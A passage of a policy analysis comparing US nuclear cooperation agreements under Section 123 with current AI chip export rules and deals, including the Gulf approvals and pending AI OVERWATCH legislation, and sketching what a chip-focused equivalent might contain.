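- With Saudi Arabia, the two governments signed in July 2026, and the review by Congress was due to end in mid-December.
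- With Armenia, Vice President Vance and Prime Minister Pashinyan declared the negotiations complete in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *US, Armenia ink nuclear deal as VP Vance pushes peace dividend* (2026) makes clear that they signed a statement to that effect, and not the agreement.
- Malaysia had signed only a memorandum on nuclear cooperation when it said it was ready to begin talks on an agreement, according to TRT World's *Malaysia, US ink deal on civil nuclear cooperation*.

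Thailand's agreement took effect after the order but was signed in January 2025, before Trump took office. By September 2026, when Kerr and Nikitin updated their table, the government had not brought into force any agreement signed after the order. To bring 20 into force by January 2029, it would have to complete one about every six weeks from then on. Reviews can overlap, so this is not impossible, but the start has been slow.

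The target of 20 agreements may also weaken the American negotiating position. A partner that knows American negotiators need another signature can hold out for easier terms on enrichment or inspections, and the negotiators have less reason to refuse them.

Congress has passed a law that, according to PolicyRisk's summary, requires the State Department to try to renew or renegotiate agreements that expire within ten years of 18 December 2025, and to report to Congress within a year. South Korea's agreement is covered because its first term ends on 24 November 2035, just over three weeks before that period closes. The executive order's ten-year period ends six months too early to include it.

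## On what terms are large AI chip exports approved today?

The Commerce Department approves large AI chip exports under general export control law, without requiring a bilateral agreement first. It doesn't normally require a licence for exports to much of the world. Some recent deals with Gulf governments look a little like Section 123 agreements because the partner made promises in return for access, but American officials chose the terms and have published only some of them.

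### The law behind a chip licence

BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1753 of that Act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Act has no counterpart to Section 123's nine guarantees. BIS decides which chips need a licence, for which destinations and on what conditions, and can change these decisions by issuing a new rule.

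The US power over re-exports resembles the consent right in paragraph (5). A Saudi data centre that wanted to resell advanced chips to a Chinese company would need a BIS licence. But export control law puts the duty to get permission on the seller, whereas in a Section 123 agreement the partner government promises that there will be no transfers without US consent. BIS would probably need help from the Saudi authorities to investigate a seller who resold chips without a licence.

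Until November 2026, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS also required them for chips going to companies anywhere in the world with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Close allies are mostly outside these rules. An American company can normally send 100,000 chips to a Norwegian firm in Norway without a licence, but exporting one coolant pump for a reactor there would require both a Section 123 agreement and an NRC licence.

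### What Congress is told

Officials don't have to show Congress a chip deal before it takes effect, and there is no waiting period. Licence applications are confidential. Section 1761 of the Act lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee request them, but members need to know enough about a deal to ask, and the committee can't normally publish what it receives. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in November 2026 House Democrats were seeking records of an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore, after the exports had already happened.

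Congress has more say over published rules than over individual licences. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send Congress their new rules, and it can overturn one by joint resolution. The Act does not cover individual licences. The President can veto the resolution, and opponents of the rule would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, as they would with a nuclear agreement.

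### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration came closest to a general system of terms in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the "diffusion rule") created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and sorted countries into three tiers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the tiers as follows.

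| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners | Exempt from licensing |
| 2 | Most of the world | Limits on total computing power; approval likely for validated data centres |
| 3 | China, Russia, North Korea and others | BIS would presume against a licence |

For the middle tier, BIS split its existing programme for validated data centres into "national" and "universal" status. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that national status came with a ceiling for each country, while universal status limited how a company could spread its computing power around the world. Both carried security conditions. The baseline security duties were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

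The White House said in January 2025 that buyers without validated status could import up to about 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government could double that cap by signing an arrangement with the United States and aligning its export control, clean energy and technology security policies with American ones. This was the closest thing yet to a Section 123 agreement for chips, because a foreign government would have made promises in return for a larger supply. But a country could have bought chips without signing, and Congress would not have reviewed the arrangements.

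Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and some partner governments, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told his enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. BIS did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026, so for eighteen months the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS enforced only for some destinations and buyers. This caused enough confusion that BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that an older restriction on Chinese-headquartered companies still applied everywhere (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

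To drop one of the nine nuclear guarantees, a President needs a vote in both houses. Officials dropped the chip rule with an announcement.

### The Gulf deals of 2025

The United States and the UAE agreed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Neither government appears to have published the full text. According to a White House summary, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. This is the best-known figure from the agreement, but it has no official backing.

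On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* summarises the approvals but is not the text of the licences. It did not set out the security and reporting requirements, and added only that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open at the time. BIS promised to monitor compliance but did not publish how it would do so.

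The amounts were small compared with the plans for the region. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts. The institute supports the deals, but in January 2026 it asked the department to publish the requirements, arguing that chipmakers and data centre operators need to know the standard before they invest.

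### The UAE without licences

Eight months later, BIS removed the licence requirement for the main UAE buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the full text, which took effect on 10 July. Three groups can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
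- G42 and a related company, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that press reports calling the whole country licence-free were wrong. BIS also kept its worldwide restrictions on certain uses and users. BIS said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

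The published rule sets no limit on the number of chips and doesn't specify whether the November 2025 security and reporting requirements still apply to G42. It names the UAE's armed forces as approved buyers, whereas paragraph (3) of Section 123a bans every military use of American nuclear exports.

The approval for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the two companies must apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. The notice doesn't define that phrase. The Secretary of Commerce decides on new applications for the list within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments can review ordinary licence applications, but the rule states no role for them in this decision.

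BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help during the 2026 war with Iran and its system of trade controls. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. These are reasonable grounds for trusting the government, but an outsider can't learn from them what happens inside a particular data centre. The UAE is the only country in its new, favoured group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026). Saudi Arabia is not in the group, and Humain still needs licences.

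### Investment and payment as terms

In February 2026 the Commerce Department had sent other agencies a draft rule that would have applied such bargaining to the whole world. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The department never published the draft, so its terms are known only from the press:

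- Foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government to the American government.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the draft considered requiring foreign investment in American data centres, or security guarantees.
- Buyers of medium-sized installations would have had to allow on-site inspections by American officials, according to a less direct account in 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

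The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). An American official later said it "was always a draft and remains a draft".

Press accounts do not make clear whether the draft let governments choose between investment and security guarantees. If it did, a rich country could have avoided the security terms by funding American data centres. That money could help the United States keep its lead in computing power, but it would not stop smuggling in the buyer's country.

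In August 2025 BIS also approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service identifies two possible legal problems: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and export control law forbids BIS from charging fees for licences. Some former officials objected to trading security decisions for revenue.

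BIS can choose to publish its conditions, as it did in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed how it reviews licences for certain chips going to China. The text, in the Federal Register (2026), requires the exporter to certify that American buyers have enough supply, that production for China will not take factory capacity from them, and that the recipient has shown "sufficient security procedures". Independent testers in the United States must also check the chip's performance. "Sufficient" is vague, but outsiders can at least read the criteria BIS uses to judge these sales to China, which they can't do for the November 2025 sales to G42 and Humain.

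### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the draft rule disappeared, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program. President Trump had ordered the program in July 2025, as part of a plan to export American hardware, models, software and standards together. Groups of companies propose packages, and the government gives those it selects diplomatic help and access to federal financing.

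The programme promotes sales but doesn't authorise them. A package that includes advanced chips still needs any licence BIS requires. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the programme and the withdrawn draft as parallel efforts rather than successive steps. That seems right, because the programme did not replace the draft's proposed quantity controls or government assurances.

### The rule of November 2026

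BIS issued its current general rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main additions.

BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there may pass them on to China. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt, subject to monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

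The other addition concerns rented computing. A supplier anywhere needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese or other restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's older H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites.

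The duty continues after delivery, which makes it the closest equivalent so far to the consent rights in Section 123. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that installs chips for local customers must get permission before later renting that much computing to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already renting it out this way have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers must also ask about a data centre's customers. If the operator won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

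The same rule gave BIS more control over who uses the chips, but it also abolished the Data Center Validated End User programme, whose reviews were BIS's main published arrangement for inspecting the chips on site. When the programme began, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that host governments had to assure the United States that technology supplied under it would be "safe and secure".

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act to give it authority over the practice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS now appears to claim that authority under the 2018 Act. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A Council on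 Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen this happen before. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

### The terms compared

The Saudi nuclear agreement is in the first row for comparison. "Can overturn" refers to the Congressional Review Act.

| Deal or rule | Published text | Minimum conditions | Inspection | Consent to re-export | Role of Congress |
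|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Section 123 agreement, 2026 | Yes, except two side letters | Nine, set by statute | IAEA | US consent, promised by the partner | Review before entry into force |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (dropped in May) | Yes | Tiers, caps and security duties | On-site reviews of validated data centres | BIS licence, with exceptions | Could overturn |
| US-UAE framework, May 2025 | Official summary only | Matching investment; protection against diversion | None announced | No separate term announced | None |
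| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | Official summary only | 35,000 chips each; security terms unpublished | BIS monitoring, method unpublished | BIS licence for restricted buyers | None before approval |
| Draft rule, March 2026 (withdrawn) | No | Investment or guarantees, as reported | On-site for some buyers, as reported | Not reported | None |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Yes | Buyer must be on the list; no limit on chips | None in the rule | BIS licence for unlisted UAE buyers and restricted destinations | Can overturn |
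| General rule, November 2026 | Yes | Licences for listed countries and for large rentals to restricted companies | Customer checks by suppliers; no new right to visit | BIS licence, also for some changes of use | Can overturn |

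## What would an AI equivalent contain, and would it work?

No bill in Congress appears to copy Section 123 for AI chips. Some proposals would obtain promises from foreign governments, some would write conditions into law, and some would let Congress review sales before they happen. An AI equivalent would do all three in one statute. It would probably control where chips go better than what people do with them.

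### How close the existing proposals come

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a group of countries that would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI systems, sharing the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinating export controls so that outsiders could not undercut members. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

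Like Section 123, O'Keefe's plan exchanges supply for promises. But he drew loosely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, and wanted an international body to set the standards. He left the content of those standards open, partly because researchers did not yet know how to solve all the safety problems. An AI equivalent of Section 123 could start with a single partner and a fixed list of terms.

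The Commerce Department has come closer to bilateral agreements. Its January 2025 diffusion rule offered larger chip quotas to governments that signed arrangements with the United States. Its March 2026 draft rule would have required government assurances for some purchases. According to Fudan University, licensing under the draft would have depended on how much computing power a company wanted. The department dropped both rules, and neither would have sent the governments' promises to Congress for review.

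The AI OVERWATCH Act is the proposal closest to Section 123's congressional review. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, when the Trump administration was preparing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) called the idea "arms-sale style" oversight. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compared it to the review Congress has applied to arms sales since 1976.

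Under the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), BIS would send two committees a copy of each licence application, with the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions. It would have to certify that:

- the licence has enforceable means of stopping the buyer from helping an adversary's military or intelligence services;
- American customers will still have enough chips;
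- the United States will keep its advantage over the buyer's country in total computing power.

BIS would then wait 30 days, during which Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution.

This Act would create a real waiting period for congressional review, but only for individual licences to buyers linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or, in the first version, Venezuela. It would not require any commitments from the foreign government. Section 123 mostly governs trade with friendly countries, but licences for companies from those countries, such as Humain in Saudi Arabia, would not go to Congress under this Act.

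Whether the Act would let Congress block chip sales depends on the version. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren among others, keeps the certifications and the wait but contains no resolution to block a licence. Mast's June text for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), contains one but omits the fast-track voting rules of his original bill, so a committee chair could presumably stop the resolution by never scheduling a vote.

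Timing would be another problem. Mast's June text requires 60 days' notice instead of 30 for licences submitted between 10 July and 7 September, when members of Congress are often away. But read literally, it still requires Congress to enact its resolution within the first 30 days. Congress would have to pass it by about day 18 to leave time for a veto and an override.

The June text would also loosen some export controls by letting a "trusted" American company send chips without the usual licence to any country not under a US arms embargo, provided the company kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, the company would have to meet security standards, pass annual audits or attestations, and keep at least half its computing power in the United States. These conditions are the closest the Act comes to setting minimum terms for a foreign data centre, but they bind the company and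 not the host government, so Saudi Arabia, for example, could host a very large American-owned site without signing any agreement.

In July 2026 Banks got his version into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That version would have extended the ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries for 18 months. The Korea Times reported that the White House later added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues found that by late November lawmakers were circulating wording that would make the ban permanent for China and extend it to remote access. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that Nvidia, which had long resisted tighter controls, was now open to supporting limits on exports to adversaries.

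The Act was still pending on 3 December. A Brookings scholar told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. The head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing, though this was an informed guess.

Another bill, the SAFE CHIPS Act, would for 30 months bar buyers in four adversary countries from getting better chips than they already can. After that, according to The Jerusalem Post, the Commerce Department would have to brief Congress a month before changing its rules. The bill doesn't require a bilateral agreement either.

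### The nine requirements, translated

The table gives a possible chip counterpart for each paragraph of Section 123a. Terms marked "illustrative" do not come from a known bill or published plan.

| Section 123a | Chip counterpart | Who has proposed it | What exists already | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Safeguards on American exports, with no end date | Inventories and location checks for as long as the chips work | Avellar and Grunewald; sponsors of the Chip Security Act | Export records; Nvidia's planned checks at some foreign cloud companies | A chip's location does not reveal its user |
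| (2) Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities | Monitoring of every large data centre in the country, including those with Chinese chips | O'Keefe, for members of his group | No comparable duty | The host may refuse to open sites that contain nothing American |
| (3) No explosive or military use | A list of banned uses, such as weapons design | O'Keefe, through controls built into chips; Mast, for adversaries' military use | BIS restrictions on certain uses and users | The same chips do banned and ordinary work |
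| (4) Right of return | A right to recall chips or switch them off | Illustrative | Nothing in the published Gulf terms | The host must cooperate, or the chip must contain a lock |
| (5) Consent to retransfer | Consent before resale or large rentals to restricted companies | Sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act, for rentals | BIS re-export licences; the November 2026 rental rule | The host government has made no promise to enforce the rules |
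| (6) Adequate physical security | A published security level for each site | Mast, for trusted American companies, without fixed levels | Unpublished conditions for G42 and Humain | The host government may itself be the thief |
| (7) Consent to enrichment and reprocessing | Consent before anyone trains a model above a set size | Illustrative | A licence for large rentals to Chinese companies | Better methods make any size limit out of date |
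| (8) Approved storage for weapons-usable material | Approved sites for the most dangerous model weights | Illustrative, though O'Keefe wants security standards for whoever holds them | AI companies' own policies | Nobody has an agreed measure of danger |
| (9) The same terms for plants built with sensitive technology | The same terms for chip factories built with American know-how | Illustrative | Export controls on chipmaking technology | Know-how is hard to trace |

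Paragraphs (1), (5) and (6) would be the easiest to adapt to chips, because BIS already covers part of what they require. An agreement would add the host government's promise to let inspectors in, investigate missing chips and prosecute people who resell them, which BIS can't get by putting conditions on an American seller.

An equivalent of paragraph (2) would be much harder to negotiate. Without it, a government could use American chips for work it was willing to show inspectors and Chinese chips for everything else. The United States eventually got almost every buyer to accept the nuclear version because the other main suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992. Chip suppliers have no such rule, and China would have little reason to adopt one.

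The promises countries make under Section 123 also cover material "produced through the use of" American exports, such as plutonium made from American fuel. The table leaves out this part, which may matter more than any single paragraph of the section. For chips, the equivalent product would be the weights of a model trained on them. If an agreement covered only the hardware, a company could train a model at an approved site and then copy the weights to a data centre outside the agreement.

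Covering the weights would close that gap, but it would also give the United States a claim over a large share of the world's advanced models, including many that foreign companies had designed and paid for. Negotiators would also have to decide how far the claim extended, because developers often use one model's output to train another, and the second model might never run on an American chip. A workable clause would probably cover only models above an agreed level of capability and exclude ordinary business software.

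O'Keefe warns that comparing chips with highly enriched uranium is imperfect, because chips have a much wider range of harmless uses. The warning is fair, but it applies less to a comparison with Section 123 trade, because most of that trade involves power reactors and low-enriched fuel, which also have ordinary civil uses.

### Taking chips back or switching them off

Chips would be much easier to return than a reactor. Nvidia's newer systems commonly hold 72 chips per rack, so 200,000 chips would fill about 2,800 racks, which workers could unplug and ship. Compensation would also be simpler, because used chips have a market price.

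A government that had just broken an agreement could refuse to hand over the chips, which is also the main weakness of the nuclear right of return. Taking the chips back might come too late. If a company had already used them to train a dangerous model, it would still have the model's weights.

A lock inside each chip would reduce the need for the host's cooperation. For example, a chip could require a digitally signed permission that expires after 90 days. The American authorities would normally renew it automatically. If they stopped, every chip at the site would stop working within 90 days, and no one would have to enter the building. The lock would have to be installed before export, so it would not help with chips already abroad.

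O'Keefe mentions hardware that could stop people from using chips outside an approved setting, but says nobody yet knows how well it would resist a well-funded attacker. A government that physically held 200,000 chips could spend years trying to defeat the lock, and would need to succeed only once if every chip had the same flaw. Attackers would also have strong reasons to target the key that signs the permissions. Whoever stole it could keep banned chips running, and an attacker who blocked the renewals could shut down computing that hospitals and banks relied on.

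Partners would also worry that the United States might use the lock for unrelated purposes, and the nuclear record gives them reason to. Congress formally suspended nuclear cooperation with China in 1990 because of the killings in Beijing, not because of a breach of the agreement. An AI chip agreement could limit this risk by listing the breaches that allow a shutdown and requiring notice first, as the UAE's nuclear agreement does for termination. The partner would still have to trust the United States to follow the text, since the partner could not stop a shutdown itself.

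Partners might accept such terms if they got something in return. A chip security amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have officials consider more flexible export rules for products with security mechanisms. The amendment doesn't concern remote shutdown, but it suggests a possible bargain in which a buyer accepts more control over its chips in exchange for easier access to them.

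### One sale of 200,000 chips

Suppose a Saudi company wants 200,000 chips for a new data centre. The heaviest terms considered in the withdrawn draft rule of March 2026 were for purchases of this size. The site would need about 400 megawatts, based on the Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt. Under an AI equivalent, the US and Saudi governments would first have to sign an agreement and then wait 90 days while Congress reviewed it.

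Nvidia now aims to release a new generation of data centre chips about once a year, so a 90-day review would last about a quarter of a generation. The review could easily take longer. Congress's review of the Saudi nuclear agreement was due to end 111 calendar days after Trump submitted it, and the second review of the Russian agreement in 2010 took about seven months, more than half a chip generation.

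At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, the order would be worth $8 billion. Financing it at 8 per cent a year while the chips sat in a warehouse for 90 days would cost about $160 million, or 2 per cent of the price. That may be tolerable for a purchase with serious security consequences. The company might also lose customers to a competitor that could start sooner.

Most of that cost is avoidable, because a 400-megawatt data centre normally takes longer than 90 days to build and connect to the grid. Congress could review the agreement during construction, before Nvidia had made the chips. The delay would hurt much more if the building already existed and the operator only wanted to replace old chips.

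The rules for later deliveries therefore matter a great deal. If Nvidia delivered the order in eight batches of 25,000, a single framework agreement would require one 90-day review. If Congress instead reviewed every batch, and BIS could not submit one until the previous one had cleared, the reviews would take 720 days, or about two chip generations. Overlapping reviews would remove most of that delay, but Congress would still have to examine eight submissions, and opponents could try to stop the project at each one, even after it was partly built.

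Section 123 avoids this by having Congress review the framework once and leaving individual exports to the NRC. BIS could take the NRC's role for chips. The framework should set its ceiling in computing power, because 200,000 chips may provide a very different amount of it in 2030. Today, 200,000 chips like Nvidia's older H100 come to about 3.2 billion units of total processing performance, the measure BIS already uses. If later chips were five times as powerful, the same ceiling would allow only 40,000 of them, and exceeding it would require another review.

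The company would want a ceiling that rose each year. That could be reasonable, but the increase would be written into the text that Congress reviewed, rather than happening unnoticed when a new generation of chips came out.

### What a statute would add

Lau and colleagues describe one result of leaving chip licences to the Commerce Department alone. By 11 May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but the public learned the numbers only on 19 November, when Mast's committee released the licensing records. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, and both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May.

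Published terms can still be lenient. The January 2026 rule for H200 sales to China has published technical limits, requires exporters to attest that their buyers check their customers, and caps shipments at half of each chip's American sales. According to an analysis in Lawfare, China could still acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Critics could calculate this only because the cap was public, and they cannot do the same for the security conditions on G42 and Humain because those are not public.

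A government can publish an agreement and still withhold some of its terms, as with the two secret side letters to the Saudi nuclear agreement. The disclosure rules in an AI equivalent would need to cover side letters and specify which commercial details may stay confidential.

A statute would also be harder for the next President to drop. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the pending bills would turn export control into law that "a future president could not trade away over dinner". According to the column, a measure giving American chip buyers priority disappeared from the defence bill in late 2025, and weeks later the administration cleared H200 sales to China in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue.

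Nuclear law partly supports this argument. The nine guarantees have remained in law since 1978, apart from the exception Congress made for India, whereas officials dropped the diffusion rule after four months. But American policy on enrichment, which the guarantees do not ban, has changed repeatedly. A law can protect minimum requirements fairly well, but presidents remain free to bargain over anything beyond them.

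Equal treatment would work in much the same way. BIS now treats G42 much more favourably than Humain. Under a common minimum, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have to accept the same terms on resale, inspection and security, though the United States could still offer faster licensing to the partner it trusted more.

Congress would have to choose that minimum carefully, because negotiators would probably struggle to get more. Saudi Arabia could refuse the Additional Protocol and the ban on enrichment partly because neither was among the nine requirements. If a chip law did not cover rented computing, for example, a partner asked to accept terms on it could point out that the law did not require them.

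### Would a law be too rigid?

AI hardware changes quickly, and Congress rarely updates technical laws on time. Under Mast's June text, for example, BIS could license a powerful old chip for export to an adversary but have to refuse a weaker new one. The text would ban exports to adversaries of any chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, so BIS could still license an H100, at about 15,800, after the notice period. But it would also ban any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scores 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. This second limit is presumably meant to stop companies from designing new chips for China just below the main one.

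BIS could not correct this quickly, because it would have to wait until 24 months after the government delivered a required AI strategy and then get a majority vote from an interagency committee.

The usual solution is to put the commitment in the statute and the numerical limits in regulations, as Congress did for nuclear physical protection. Officials could then change the limits without Congress, but they could also weaken them. Letting BIS tighten a limit immediately but requiring it to notify Congress before relaxing one would address much of that concern.

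A chip law could also copy the President's power to exempt an agreement from a requirement if Congress votes to approve the agreement. But presidents might use vague wording to avoid that vote, and they would be more tempted to do so with chips because the terms are newer and less precise than those in nuclear agreements.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman compares the pending chip bills to a law he voted for in 1998. That law put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts, which buyers could order without American permission. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half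 of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

The Business Times makes the related argument that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) likewise warns that requiring chip exporters to provide certifications would speed up China's own efforts.

These last two arguments concern sales to China. An AI equivalent would mostly affect buyers such as Saudi Arabia, which have no Huawei of their own and would have to import chips. Huawei's 572,000 chips went to customers in China, so that figure isn't evidence that it could fill a large foreign order. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China's best AI chips were much less capable than American ones. While that remains true, a buyer that switched to Chinese chips would give up a lot of capability.

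The satellite example is still a serious warning about the longer term. The nuclear record is mixed. Euratom, whose members were building their own enrichment plants, could resist American terms, but Jordan and Saudi Arabia did not quickly obtain reactors from a rival supplier. Strict terms seem to do the most damage when another supplier already has a comparable product, which could happen for chips within a few years. When officials cite Chinese competition as a reason to relax a term, Congress should ask for evidence of rival offers, such as prices, delivery dates and quantities.

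### Who would inspect?

No international body inspects chips. O'Keefe points out that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop, and that the methods for AI would have to be different. He suggests that an international organisation could set standards and carry out inspections, while members could also review one another and use their own intelligence services.

The United States would not have to wait for such a body. A chip agreement could start as the early nuclear agreements did, with American inspections. Officials or approved auditors would count the chips and check the records.

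To avoid long gaps between inspections, like those between American visits to some foreign nuclear sites, the agreement would need a right to visit at short notice, a minimum number of visits a year and a budget for the inspectors. The budget could be the hardest to secure because BIS is short of staff. The partner might reasonably ask for similar access to American data centres that hold its citizens' data.

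### Would it control what people do with the chips?

The comparison with nuclear exports is weakest on US approval rights, because customers can rent a chip without moving it. The United States can approve reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel case by case because it is rare and needs a special plant, but a cloud company may serve thousands of customers a day, and no government could approve each customer.

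An agreement could still help with the largest users. BIS's rental rule relies on suppliers to question foreign operators about their customers, and local privacy law might stop an operator from answering. The host government could remove that obstacle and require operators to keep customer records. It could also investigate front companies on its own territory, which BIS would struggle to do alone.

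O'Keefe would extend export controls to large amounts of cloud computing. If several host countries accepted the same terms, customers would find it harder to switch between countries. Someone could still avoid the controls by dividing a project among many small accounts. With reasonable luck, the United States could detect the biggest misuse, but it would probably miss the rest.

### Do chips go out of date too fast?

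A data centre operator may want to replace its chips after about five years, and by then a right to take them back would be worth little. A 30-year agreement would also be far too long, since nobody can say which hardware will matter in 2056.

Yet rapid change gives the supplier more influence. A partner that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying chips, and each new order gives the United States a chance to check whether the partner has kept its promises. A threat to withhold the next generation of chips could matter more than a threat to recall those already delivered. Nuclear fuel gives a supplier similar influence, although another country can weaken it by supplying the fuel instead, as France did for India's Tarapur plant.

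A term of about five years would suit chips better than one of 30. The agreement should expire unless both governments renew it. Automatic renewal removes the pressure to improve old terms, as Japan's nuclear agreement shows. The promises on resale, security and inspection would have to continue for chips already delivered, as nuclear safeguards do after an agreement ends. Otherwise a partner could wait five years and sell 200,000 used chips to the highest bidder.
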